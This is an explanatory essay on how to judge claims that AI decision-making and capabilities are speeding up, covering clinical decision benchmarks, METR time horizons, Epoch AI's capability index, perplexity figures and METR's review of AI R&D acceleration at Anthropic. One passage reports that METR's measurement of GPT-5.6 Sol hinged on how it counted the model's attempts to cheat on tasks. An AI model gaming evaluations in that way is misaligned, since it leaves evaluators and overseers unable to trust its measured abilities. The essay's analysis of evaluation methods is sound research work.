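# Is AI decision-making improving faster, or is it overhyped? How to judge the evidence

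## What a claim of fast progress asserts

AI decision-making is the use of AI systems to choose or recommend an action when the choice has consequences and the outcome is uncertain. The systems range from risk scores that hospitals have used for years to large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text and can answer questions, write software and operate other programs. Many organisations that build programmes around these systems, such as a military planning experiment, a diagnostic tool or a robotaxi service, say that their systems now decide better than they did a year ago. Some also say that the improvement is getting faster.

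Others regard much of this as hype. *Beyond the AI hype*, a primer for policymakers by the European think tank CFG, discusses the common doubt about whether AI is "actually improving or just getting better at taking tests". The question can't be settled as worded, because "improving" could mean higher test scores or fewer deaths on a hospital ward, and one can change without the other.

### Answering, predicting and deciding

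People often confuse answering questions, making predictions and making decisions. In a hospital ward, a language model can answer an exam question about which drug treats a given infection, and a warning score can predict that a patient has a 15% chance of needing intensive care by tomorrow. Someone must then decide whether to treat the patient now, move her or wait.

An exam question supplies the possible answers and enough information to choose one. *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026) lists both features as limits of its own test, since a real patient's record may not contain enough information to settle the answer. A prediction can be checked against what happens, because the outcome doesn't depend on what the forecaster thinks. A decision affects what happens, so *Prescriptive Machine Learning for Automated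 Decision Making* (2021) treats decision-making as a separate problem, with no existing correct answer for a system to discover.

Scantamburlo, Baumann and Heitz (2023), in *On Prediction-Modelers and Decision-Makers*, put the difference into a formula. The expected utility of a decision D is the value of each possible outcome y, weighted by its probability:

E(U(D)) = Σ P(y | D) · U(y | D)

A prediction supplies the probabilities for a decision, but the values have to come from somewhere else. The same arithmetic applies to a bank loan and a hospital patient. Let p be the predicted probability that a patient is deteriorating, B the benefit of treating her if she is, and H the harm of treating her if she is not. If doing nothing counts as zero, treatment is worthwhile when pB exceeds (1 − p)H, that is, when p is above H/(B + H). The threshold is 10% if the benefit is nine times the harm,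 and 25% if it is three times the harm. A patient with a predicted probability of 15% should therefore be treated in the first case but not in the second.

An accurate prediction can support a harmful decision. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical medical centre that wants to give palliative radiotherapy to fewer dying cancer patients because of its side effects. The centre builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth, and reserves the treatment for patients with the best outlook, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre withholds it from the people it would have helped. They die sooner, and the model then separates short survivors from long ones even better than before, so anyone tracking only predictive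 accuracy would record a success. Accuracy can also mislead in the opposite direction. If staff treat high-risk patients well, they can prevent the predicted event, which makes the model look less accurate.

After a warning score flags a hospital patient, much work remains before anyone can choose a treatment. Pulick, Carey and colleagues (2026), in *Treatment Recommendations for Clinical Deterioration on the Wards*, started from 3,995 hospital stays in which an early warning score had flagged a patient as high-risk. Physicians who read the charts found true deterioration in 2,480 of them; the rest were false alarms. The team then trained models to predict which of ten treatments each patient needed. The physicians had to label the right treatments themselves, because hospital records show what a patient received but not whether it was right, and a model trained only on those records would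 copy existing practice. The models' average chance of ranking a patient who needed a treatment above one who did not ranged from 0.66 for anticoagulants to 0.87 for drugs against irregular heartbeat, where random guessing would score 0.5. The study used only past cases, so we cannot tell from it whether any patient would have done better with the models' recommendations.

Skill at answering questions carries over only partly to making decisions. *Do Clinical Models Change Treatment Decisions?* (Cho, Zhang and Chunara, 2026) presents 2,015 short synthetic cases in which a new fact about the patient, such as an allergy or an interacting drug, can make the usual treatment wrong. It compares results on these cases with results on MedQA, a set of medical examination questions. Both are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare AI systems. Six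 language models scored 93–96% on MedQA and 62–69% on the new cases. Their ranking also changed, with DeepSeek R1 second on MedQA and second to last on the new cases. The new cases are only a step towards real decisions, because they still offered a list of options and their correct answers came from a database of drug and disease relations.

Most of those models date from 2024 and 2025, but *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) suggests that newer ones have not closed the gap. Its ten models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, averaged 0.897 out of 1 on clinical foundations and 0.236 on evidence-based decision-making, where the best model scored 0.459. The two scores use different criteria, so the size of the difference has no exact meaning, but it is hard to read them as measures of the same skill.

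### The five parts of a claim

Suppose a company announces, "Our ward assistant now makes better treatment decisions than doctors, and it is improving faster than ever." No observation could show this claim to be false. The example is invented, but announcements in this style are fairly common.

A claim of fast progress can be checked only if it specifies a system, a task, a measure, a baseline and a period. The following example includes all five. In May 2026, version 3 of an AI assistant, working from the written record, chose the same treatment as a panel of three physicians in 88% of 500 past ward cases. Junior doctors who read the same records matched the panel in 79% of cases, and version 2 had matched it in 76% in May 2025.

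If the release mentions only "our AI", a hospital cannot know whether the product on sale is the one that was tested. Identifying the exact system matters more for an agent, an AI system that takes a series of actions with tools instead of giving one answer. An agent's results depend on its harness, the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts during a test, so the same model in two harnesses counts as two systems when judging a claim.

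If a claim doesn't name the task, "treatment decisions" might turn out to be examination questions, and readers would miss the drop of some 30 points that Cho and colleagues measured. Without a stated measure, "better" could refer to agreement with a panel, survival or cost. Cost figures need particular care. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) discusses a widely repeated claim that language models do professional tasks about a hundred times faster and cheaper than people. That claim counts only the expense of running the model, not the hours people spend specifying and checking the work.

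A baseline is whatever one compares the system with: human staff, an older system or a simple rule. Simple rules can do well. At the hospital where Pulick and colleagues tested their models, 300 of the 622 patients needed an antimicrobial drug, so a rule that recommended one for everybody would have been right 48% of the time. A system that was right almost 50% of the time there would be no real improvement on that rule. Human baselines depend heavily on what the humans may use. Margondai and colleagues cite a diagnostic system that scored 80–85.5% on hard published cases where physicians averaged 20%, but the physicians were generalists who could not use search engines or consult colleagues.

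The period over which a gain was made is easy to overlook. Version 3 beat version 2 by 12 points in one year. The same gain over five years would be fairly unimpressive.

### Level, rate and acceleration

The claim "faster than ever" requires more evidence than the checkable release provides. One score gives a level, and two dated scores give a rate of progress. Showing acceleration, which is a rise in that rate on a stated scale, requires at least three dated scores.

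If version 1 of the assistant scored 60% in May 2024, the gains are 16 points in the first year and 12 in the second, so progress has slowed. But the error rate fell from 40% to 24% and then to 12%, a cut of two fifths followed by a cut of one half, so by that measure progress has sped up. Both calculations are correct. A percentage score has a ceiling at 100, so gains in points must eventually shrink however good the system becomes. Near the bottom of the scale, gains in points can grow even when progress is steady. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, blames some of his own failed forecasts on this. He explains that with steady progress on a logarithmic curve, a move from 2% to 4% is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%.

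The same trouble arises with the time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a system completes at a stated success rate. Between 2019 and 2025 the 50% horizon doubled about every seven months, by the estimate of METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. Growth over a year is 2 raised to the number of doublings, so a seven-month doubling time gives 2^(12/7), or about 3.3-fold, and a four-month doubling time gives 2^3, or 8-fold. Starting from one hour:

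| Time elapsed | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| 1 year | 3.3 hours | 8 hours |
| 2 years | 10.8 hours | 64 hours |
| 3 years | 35 hours | 512 hours |

In the seven-month column, the system gains 2.3 hours in the first year, 7.5 in the second and almost 25 in the third. The doubling time stays the same throughout, although the curve bends upwards on an ordinary graph and looks like acceleration. On a logarithmic scale, where equal distances stand for equal multiplications, both columns are straight lines, and the four-month line is steeper. Acceleration on that scale would be a change from the first slope to the second, from 1.7 doublings a year to 3.

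A claim of acceleration compares a rate of progress with an earlier one. In November 2026, METR made such a claim about Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, and it was specific enough for a sceptic to dispute. As Mowshowitz (2026) summarises it in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, capabilities at Anthropic were advancing at roughly twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with an uncertainty range of about 1.3 to 3 times.

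### Once, every time, and in use

Agents with the same average score can also differ in how consistently they solve each task. Suppose a steady agent and an erratic agent each succeed in 80% of their attempts. The steady agent solves the same 80 tasks out of 100 on every run and never solves the other 20, while the erratic agent has an 80% chance of solving any task each time it tries. If each gets five attempts per task, the steady agent solves 80% of the tasks at least once and the same 80% every time. The erratic agent solves almost 100% of the tasks at least once (1 − 0.2^5), but only 33% all five times (0.8^5). A company that wanted to impress could report the erratic agent's result of almost 100%, but a hospital would want to know the 33% figure.

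Reliability is how consistently a system succeeds when it repeats a task or attempts a similar one. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measure one part of it by running each task several times, calculating the task's success rate p, and averaging (2p − 1)² over all tasks. An agent that either always succeeds or always fails on each task scores 1, while one that succeeds 80% of the time on every task scores 0.36. They also reworded instructions, injected faults into the tools and recorded whether an agent's stated confidence matched its results. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) also separates such properties from average accuracy.

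Across 15 models from early 2024 to mid-2026, Rabanser and colleagues found only small gains in overall reliability, while accuracy rose much more. Reliability improved moderately on customer-service tasks and barely on open-ended research tasks. Models became better at stating how confident they should be, but hardly more consistent from run to run. The study used two benchmarks with one harness each, which the researchers acknowledge is a narrow base of evidence. How much the shortfall in reliability matters depends on who acts on the output. An agent that fails unpredictably on one task in ten may be a good assistant to a doctor who checks its work, but unfit to act alone.

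A time horizon also depends on the required success rate. If a system had a constant chance of going wrong in each minute of work, its horizon at 80% success would be about a third of its horizon at 50% (ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 ≈ 0.32). Margondai and colleagues, citing an analysis of METR's data by the philosopher Toby Ord, put the ratio nearer a quarter.

Even a dependable system may change little when people use it. According to *Clinician perspectives and recommendations regarding design of clinical prediction models*, ward warning scores often fail to show better patient outcomes once hospitals deploy them, and their usefulness probably depends on whether clinicians are uncertain and whether delay is dangerous. A nurse who has already noticed that a patient is getting worse learns nothing from the alarm. Pulick and colleagues are more hopeful, citing hospital studies with promising improvements.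 Both accounts can be right if the benefit depends on the ward, but then a hospital needs to know more than a score's accuracy to decide whether to buy it.

### Two positions that can both be right

One camp holds that progress is fast and getting faster. Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened and found that superforecasters, AI researchers and he had mostly predicted slower progress than occurred. He had expected AI to reach 32% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94% by September. METR's finding about Anthropic also supports this view, although Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

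The other camp holds that AI is less useful than claimed. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam looks at the work that OpenAI and Google give their own models. At 80% success, he finds time horizons of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting the figure upward, and nine minutes at Google. Estimates based on benchmark scores are 33 and 41 times longer.

Todd and Naam disagree less than their titles suggest. Todd mostly describes company revenue and tests with clear right answers, and he agrees that no large effect on employment or GDP has appeared. Naam calls the systems impressive but objects to reading their benchmark horizons as a description of ordinary work. A model may well improve quickly on neatly specified tasks while the people working with it still spend much of their time figuring out what the task is.

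The underlying disagreement is about rates. If both horizons double at the same pace, the ratio between them stays constant, and the horizon in real work trails the benchmark one by a fixed delay. Even a hundredfold gap is fewer than seven doublings, so the delay would be a little over two years if each doubling takes four months, and nearly four years if each takes seven months. Naam's more serious charge is that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the benchmark forecasts implied. Four months of adjusted company data is weak evidence for a trend, but if the trend holds, benchmark horizons will become a worse guide to real work with every doubling.

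## Whether general measures of AI ability show a speed-up

The case that AI in general is improving faster rests largely on two measures, METR's time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) from the research organisation Epoch AI. Both combine many test results into one number per model. Neither measures decision-making directly, since most of the tests involve programming, mathematics or exam-style questions. But companies build planning and diagnostic tools on the same kinds of model, so a real speed-up in general ability would be some reason to expect one in those tools.

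### How METR calculates a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. According to METR's summary of the paper (2025), they chose to measure task length because agents often seem to have the skill for each step of a task but fail to string many steps together.

METR begins by timing people who have the relevant expertise. Its shortest tasks are questions that take a few seconds. From the long end, Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, describes a job of making a financial program run faster on graphics chips, which takes a programmer about eight hours. METR then gives the same tasks to an AI agent, records which ones it completes, and fits a logistic curve to the results:

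p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Here t is the time a person needs to do the task, p is the agent's chance of success, and β sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon, h, is the value of t at which p is one half.

Suppose an agent completes 8 out of 10 tasks that take people 15 minutes, 5 out of 10 that take an hour, and 2 out of 10 that take four hours. Its odds of success are 4 to 1, then 1 to 1, then 1 to 4. Each time the task length quadruples, the odds fall to a quarter of what they were, so β is 1 and the odds equal h/t. The agent's 50% horizon is one hour and its 80% horizon is 15 minutes. If β were 2, the success rate would fall more steeply around the same 50% horizon, and the 80% horizon would be 30 minutes. These horizons are based on how long the tasks take people, and the agent itself may need only a few minutes.

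To get a trend, METR plots the logarithm of h against each leading model's release date and draws a straight line. The original line gave the seven-month doubling time. Lee's figures for five models show how uneven the growth has been:

| Model | Release | 50% horizon | Doubling time since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | 30 seconds | |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | 4 months |
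| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | 6 months |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours | 4 months |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 3 months |

By this rough estimate, progress slowed after GPT-4 and then sped up, so the acceleration looks clearer if the comparison starts at GPT-4 rather than GPT-3.5. The original paper had already noted that the doubling time may have changed to four months in 2024, but this was based on very few data points. In January 2026 METR revised its tasks and published Time Horizon 1.1, in which the horizons of recent models double every three to four months, depending on the years included. *METR Time Horizons*, an online commentary on the revision, equates this to roughly tenfold growth a year, up from about threefold.

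### How Epoch AI combines benchmarks

Most benchmarks are useful for only a few years, until nearly every model scores close to the maximum. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method that Epoch AI uses to join many benchmarks into one long scale. They assume that the score of model m on benchmark b follows a logistic curve:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

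C_m is the model's ability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b sets how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with ability. A model scores 50% when its ability equals the difficulty.

The method can compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark. Suppose model A scores 73% on an easy benchmark and 27% on a hard one. Model B scores 50% on the hard benchmark and was not tested on the easy one. If we set the easy benchmark's difficulty to 0 and both slopes to 1, A's ability is 1, since σ(1) is about 0.73. The hard benchmark's difficulty is then 2, one unit above A's ability, since σ(−1) is about 0.27. B's ability is also 2 because it scored 50% on the hard benchmark, so we would expect it to score about 88% on the easy one.

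Ho and colleagues did this for 179 models and 38 benchmarks at once, by searching for the abilities, difficulties and slopes whose predicted scores came closest to 1,324 actual scores. Adding the same number to every ability and every difficulty would not change the predictions, so they fixed one benchmark's difficulty at zero. The published index uses a scale that is easier to read, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

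The best models' abilities rise over time in something close to a straight line, even though the calculation doesn't use release dates. The slope is 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67). This is about the distance from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5, and it corresponds to a time horizon that doubles every four to five months. The estimated gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5 is 1.0 units, compared with 0.6 from GPT-3 to GPT-4, although many people found GPT-5 the smaller advance. One possible reason, according to Ho and colleagues, is that more notable models appeared between GPT-4 and GPT-5, so users met the improvement in smaller steps.

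The estimates for individual models can be imprecise, particularly for older ones. In Epoch AI's table of September 2026, Meta's LLaMA-13B has a value of 99.9 and an interval from 90 to 106, which is wider than the frontier's typical gain in a year. A single number also doesn't show which kinds of task a model is better or worse at. Claude models did better than their index values predicted on a software benchmark and worse on one that uses images.

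*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) makes a more basic objection. Whether progress is speeding up depends on the scale used, because no measure of AI ability has equal steps the way a thermometer does. This is a fair criticism of the ECI, whose spacing comes from an assumed logistic curve. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, and it predicted scores about as well, so we can't tell from the data which spacing is right. The objection is weaker against claims about the measures themselves. For example, it can be true that the 50% horizon used to double in seven months and now doubles in four, even if nobody knows how much more able a model becomes when its horizon doubles.

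### Epoch AI's test for acceleration

A flexible curve nearly always fits past results better than a straight line because it can bend, so a good fit is weak evidence of acceleration. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) instead tested which curve best predicts later results.

The study used four measures. Two were the ECI and the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon. The third was an index that Epoch built from individual questions in several mathematics benchmarks. The fourth came from WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems in which a model gets five attempts to submit working code and has no outside tools. Epoch fitted eight curves to each measure, with y as the score and t as time:

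| Curve | Formula | What happens to the rate of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | a + bt | It stays constant |
| Reasoning split | Two separate lines | Reasoning models have their own level and rate |
| Line with a possible break | One line or two joined lines | It changes once at most |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c ln t) | It rises, but by less and less |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | It rises by the same amount every year |
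| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | It keeps rising, at a pace that depends on p |
| Exponential | a + be^(ct) | It rises by the same percentage every year |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) | It becomes infinite at the date t₀ |

Reasoning models work through a problem in a long chain of intermediate steps before answering. OpenAI released the first well-known one, o1-preview, in September 2024. METR's measure uses a logarithmic scale, so even a straight line represents exponential growth in hours.

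For the ECI, Epoch first fitted all eight curves to results up to June 2024 and used each curve to predict the results that followed. It then added the later results one at a time, refitting the curves and making new predictions each time. The starting dates for the other measures ranged from January 2024 to January 2025. Epoch chose in advance to judge the curves mainly by their prediction errors over the following six months.

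A run of minor releases can look like fast progress, so Epoch repeated its analysis with four versions of the data. One version kept only models that set a record on release, and another kept the main numbered releases of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two converted the records into daily values. Epoch also dropped single results, or blocks of a tenth of the daily data, to see whether a different curve would fit best.

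Separate trends for reasoning models and other models predicted best on three of the four measures: the ECI, METR's horizon and the mathematics index. On these measures, reasoning models started from a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. On WeirdML, a single straight line predicted best. Epoch suggests this is because companies have not trained their models for WeirdML's restricted conditions, but it also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, which makes a change of pace hard to detect.

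The three positive results overlap a good deal. The ECI includes some of the benchmarks used in the mathematics index, and Ho and colleagues found that ECI-style abilities account for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's horizons. All three lean towards programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically, so companies can train models by rewarding correct ones. Epoch warns that progress may not have sped up in the same way where answers are harder to check. Most decisions about patients or battles are harder to check.

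The reasoning split fit best, and it describes progress that moved to a faster pace and then stayed there. An exponential or hyperbolic curve would mean that progress kept getting faster. On any single measure, some of these other curves fit nearly as well as the split, so Epoch could not determine the growth rate precisely. The study is good evidence that these measures rose faster after 2024 than before, but it doesn't show that they were still accelerating in 2026.

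### How quickly a new acceleration would show

Ho and colleagues used artificial data to test how soon their method would detect a doubling in the pace of progress. They generated models whose abilities grew at a steady rate until a chosen date, such as the start of 2027, and twice as fast afterwards. Benchmarks kept getting harder at the original rate. The team simulated scores for each model on a quarter of the benchmarks and discarded those close to 0% or 100%. Using only the remaining scores, the method estimated the models' abilities and fitted two joined lines to the frontier. It flagged an acceleration if the second line was steeper than the first by more than a set ratio.

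The procedure detected the change within two to three months when random noise was moderate and every model sped up. Noise had the largest effect on detection time. Going from half the normal level to four times that level made detection take about four times as long. Detection was 27% faster when all models accelerated than when only a quarter did. The size of the acceleration made surprisingly little difference.

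But the procedure also raised many false alarms. When Ho and colleagues generated data with no acceleration, it still detected acceleration in 38% of cases on average, and in 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. Even if it caught every real doubling, an alarm would be only about 2.6 times as likely with a doubling as without one (1/0.38). Ho and colleagues recommend treating an alarm as a reason to investigate further, not as proof.

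On the real scores, the procedure placed a break in April 2024. Ability rose by 0.352 units a year before the break and 0.689 after it, a ratio of 1.95. This was just below the threshold of 2, so it did not formally count as a speed-up. Adding the sparse results from before 2023 lowered the ratio to about 1.7. METR's change in doubling time from seven months to four gives a similar ratio of 1.75. Epoch's later study makes this evidence considerably stronger because it checked predictions against later models instead of only describing the past.

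The date doesn't quite fit the view that reasoning models caused the speed-up, because April 2024 is five months before o1-preview was released. But with so few frontier models, the estimated date of the break could easily be off by several months. Epoch also says the label "reasoning models" is imprecise, because at around the same time companies began to use more computing power per answer and more reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error with a reward for success.

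### The case that growth is levelling off

Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026) that if reasoning was a single large improvement, its effect might run out. They used METR's results for 15 leading models, up to GPT-5.1 Codex Max from November 2025.

Ge and colleagues first fitted an S-shaped curve to the horizons. Such a curve rises ever faster until its inflection point and then levels off. They placed the inflection at 6 June 2025, eight months before they wrote. The curve's mean squared error was 27, against 340 for METR's exponential, but they point out that the comparison isn't fair, because METR fitted the logarithm of the horizon while they fitted the horizon itself. A curve that is wrong by a factor of two misses GPT-4's horizon by four minutes and GPT-5's by three hours. Squaring makes the second error count some 2,000 times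 as much, so to get a low error their curve mainly had to match the last few models.

Their second model has more to it. It treats a horizon as the product of two technologies:

h = γ₁ · base · (1 + γ₂ · reasoning)

"Base" stands for what a model can do without reasoning. Base ability and reasoning each follow an S-shaped curve, with inflection points in November 2024 and June 2026 respectively. Ge and colleagues prove, for a simplified version, that a product of several S-shaped curves can keep growing roughly exponentially while one technology takes over from another, and that it levels off after the last technology. If they are right, the smooth exponential trend depends on continued breakthroughs. Their forecast stays close to METR's until about July 2026 and then flattens.

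The simplified version cannot reproduce the speed-up in METR's horizons after 2024, because on a logarithmic scale a product of these curves can slow down but never speed up. The proof does not show this weakness. The fitted model avoids it because its reasoning factor starts at 1 and only later begins to multiply the result. Ge and colleagues had 15 data points and no later results to check against, and they offer levelling off as a plausible alternative, not a forecast.

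*METR Time Horizons* predicted a milder slowdown than Ge and colleagues, whose curves end in no growth. Companies had been rapidly increasing the computing power they use for reinforcement learning, and they cannot keep doing so once it takes up a large part of their budgets. The post therefore predicted that during 2026 or 2027 the horizon would return to doubling every seven months, which would still more than triple it each year.

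### Why METR's tasks ran out

Testing these predictions requires precise time-horizon estimates for 2026 models, which METR's task suite could no longer provide. Lee reports that the suite's hardest tasks take people about 30 hours and that Claude Opus 4.6 completed some of them. METR estimated that model's horizon at 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours.

To estimate where a logistic curve crosses 50%, researchers need tasks the agent fails as well as tasks it completes. On the simple curve from the earlier example, where the odds of success equal h/t, an agent with a 12-hour horizon would complete 29% of 30-hour tasks, and one with a 40-hour horizon would complete 57%. If a suite had five such tasks, the first agent would complete 1.4 on average and the second 2.9, so one or two lucky runs would be enough to make the first look like the second. Joel Becker of METR told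 Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved an earlier estimate for Opus 4.6 from about 14.5 hours to something like eight or 20.

Longer tasks would help, but people have to do them first. METR pays at least $50 an hour, so one person's attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and experienced programmers seldom have a month to spare. Long jobs in real workplaces also tend to change while people work on them, which makes success harder to judge.

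The 80% horizon is less affected, because it falls well inside the range of the existing tasks. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd puts it at about one hour for Opus 4.6. That is on the existing trend or slightly below, while the 50% horizon is slightly above it. Some METR staff suspected that noise had inflated the recent 50% figures. The case for a fresh acceleration based on the jump to 12 hours therefore relies on the less dependable of the two horizons. The gap between the horizons also affects how reliable the agent is on short tasks. With Todd's figures of 14 hours at 50% and one hour at 80%, the formula implies that the agent would fail about one in ten tasks that take a person 15 minutes.

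### Results since February 2026

The simple S-shaped curve has not held up well. A logistic curve levels off at twice its height at the inflection point. At this curve's inflection point, in June 2025, the leading horizon was still below the three hours that GPT-5 reached in August, so a curve that passes near the data should level off below about six hours. Opus 4.6 reached an estimated 12 hours, at least double that maximum, in the same month that Ge and colleagues published. The comparison is uncertain because the interval for Opus 4.6 extends down to five hours, which could still fit the curve, and because METR had changed its tasks in the meantime.

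The two-part model is harder to judge because it departs from METR's trend only in July 2026. In June, METR (2026) tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but the result depended heavily on how METR counted the model's attempts to cheat. By September, when METR (2026) evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 before its release, METR was using five other difficult tasks, including a contest to train a small language model quickly on a limited budget.

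METR published a revised measurement on 20 November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models remain weaker on tasks that require judgement than on coding. METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

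Continued exponential growth is evidence against a general plateau in mid-2026. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) provides more such evidence, reporting that the success rate of the company's agents on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% to 46% between March and October. The weak results on judgement could mean that progress levels off earlier in some kinds of work or that it has barely begun there, but a single round of tests can't show which.

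These general measures also provide little evidence of a second acceleration in 2026. Much of the excitement in the spring was about Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which made about six months of progress in two on Anthropic's internal index. Todd reports an outside estimate of about 161 for Mythos on Epoch's ECI, which is roughly on the trend since 2024, though he says it is probably a little too high. The estimate is converted from Anthropic's own numbers, so it isn't an independent check. Anthropic had been behind the leaders on the ECI, so it could have sped up by catching up, without the frontier moving any faster. Todd thinks this kind of fluke, or an unusually large increase in training, explains Mythos better than a lasting change does.

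### OpenAI's perplexity figures

In November 2026, OpenAI released a different kind of evidence, *Perplexity and Intelligence*, in which its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed that companies track the perplexity of their base models. A base model is the product of pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of a very large body of text or code. Perplexity measures how badly the model predicts. The usual form is log-perplexity, the average of −ln(q), where q is the probability the model gave to the piece that actually came next. Lower is better, and a perfect predictor would score zero.

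The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) gives the main values OpenAI measured on company code kept out of training. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A later model, which scored about 0.76, began to solve open mathematical problems. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is common, the typical probability of the correct next piece of code rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%. Pachocki expects further large changes in ability between 0.70 and 0.68, and wants companies to agree on a limit not to cross until they can monitor AI behaviour better.

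In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), Mowshowitz observes that perplexity hardly changed over the almost three years from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, then improved sharply from GPT-5.3 to GPT-6.2. The long flat stretch fits the two-part model of Ge and colleagues, who claim that base ability had stopped driving progress and that reasoning had taken over. The improvement since then goes against their forecast, because base models have started to improve again at about the time when reasoning was supposed to level off. Mowshowitz takes the figures as further evidence that progress is accelerating.

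Perplexity alone would have been a poor guide to the earlier speed-up, though. It barely changed while METR's 50% horizon rose from four minutes for GPT-4 to about six hours for GPT-5.2, a ninetyfold increase. Pachocki acknowledges that this happened because reasoning makes a model more capable without lowering its perplexity. A sharp fall in perplexity may therefore be as loosely related to practical ability as the long flat stretch was.

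Toby Ord, the philosopher who analysed METR's horizons, suspects that the shape of OpenAI's graph may also be an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that the held-out data set was small. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI also changed how it splits text into pieces, and it may not have corrected for the change. Comparing companies is harder still, because each uses its own data and its own way of splitting text. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Microsoft's AI chief raised this problem, while researchers at Google DeepMind objected that a low perplexity score doesn't prove a model accurate.

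Mowshowitz, for example, found GPT-6.2 Astra, the newest of the models with much better perplexity, more intelligent than its predecessors but worse in many practical respects. He kept using Claude Opus 5.5 for most of his work.

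## Whether AI is speeding up AI development at Anthropic

General measures of AI ability mostly track released models, so they miss what a company is using privately. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, draws on Anthropic's private records. It is the source of the claim that Anthropic's pace of progress has roughly doubled, and it identifies AI as the probable main reason.

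AI research and development (AI R&D) includes writing the code that trains models, running experiments and deciding which ideas are worth an expensive training run. AI speeds up its own development if models do enough of this work for the next model to be finished sooner. Test scores can show that Anthropic's models are improving faster but not why, so METR needed other evidence of the cause.

### How METR examined Anthropic

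METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they did the work of about two and a half full-time people and held about 15 interviews with employees. Mowshowitz reproduces METR's summary of the data it saw, which included benchmark scores for unreleased models, the computing power used for training, headcount, the amount of code written, spending on AI agents, and surveys in which teams estimated how much AI helped them. Two of the Anthropic researchers who knew most about the subject met METR often, collected data and commented on the analysis.

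METR did not try out the unreleased models, and it did not ask to, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). The assessment was therefore closer to an audit of Anthropic's records than an independent measurement. Anthropic could also turn down requests for data, and midway through the assessment it withdrew a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer.

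METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for free, mostly for data analysis. One member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticised a company's redactions. These ties are a reason for some caution, but nobody else outside Anthropic had looked at so much of the evidence.

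### How much faster the scores rose

METR measured progress with the AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI, which Anthropic can also calculate for models used only inside the company. METR dated those models by the day most employees got access to them. It then compared the slope of the scores before and after October 2025.

The later slope was 1.9 times as steep. By this measure, as Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report, Anthropic made as much progress in the past year as it had from October 2023 to October 2025. METR gave several other figures as well:

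| Estimate | Multiple of the earlier rate | What it allows for |
|---|---|---|
| Main AECI result | 1.9 | One chosen method of analysis |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 | Uncertainty in each model's score |
| Other methods of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 | Different assumptions, such as how task difficulty varies |
| All developers' models included | 1.4 | A comparison that goes beyond Anthropic |
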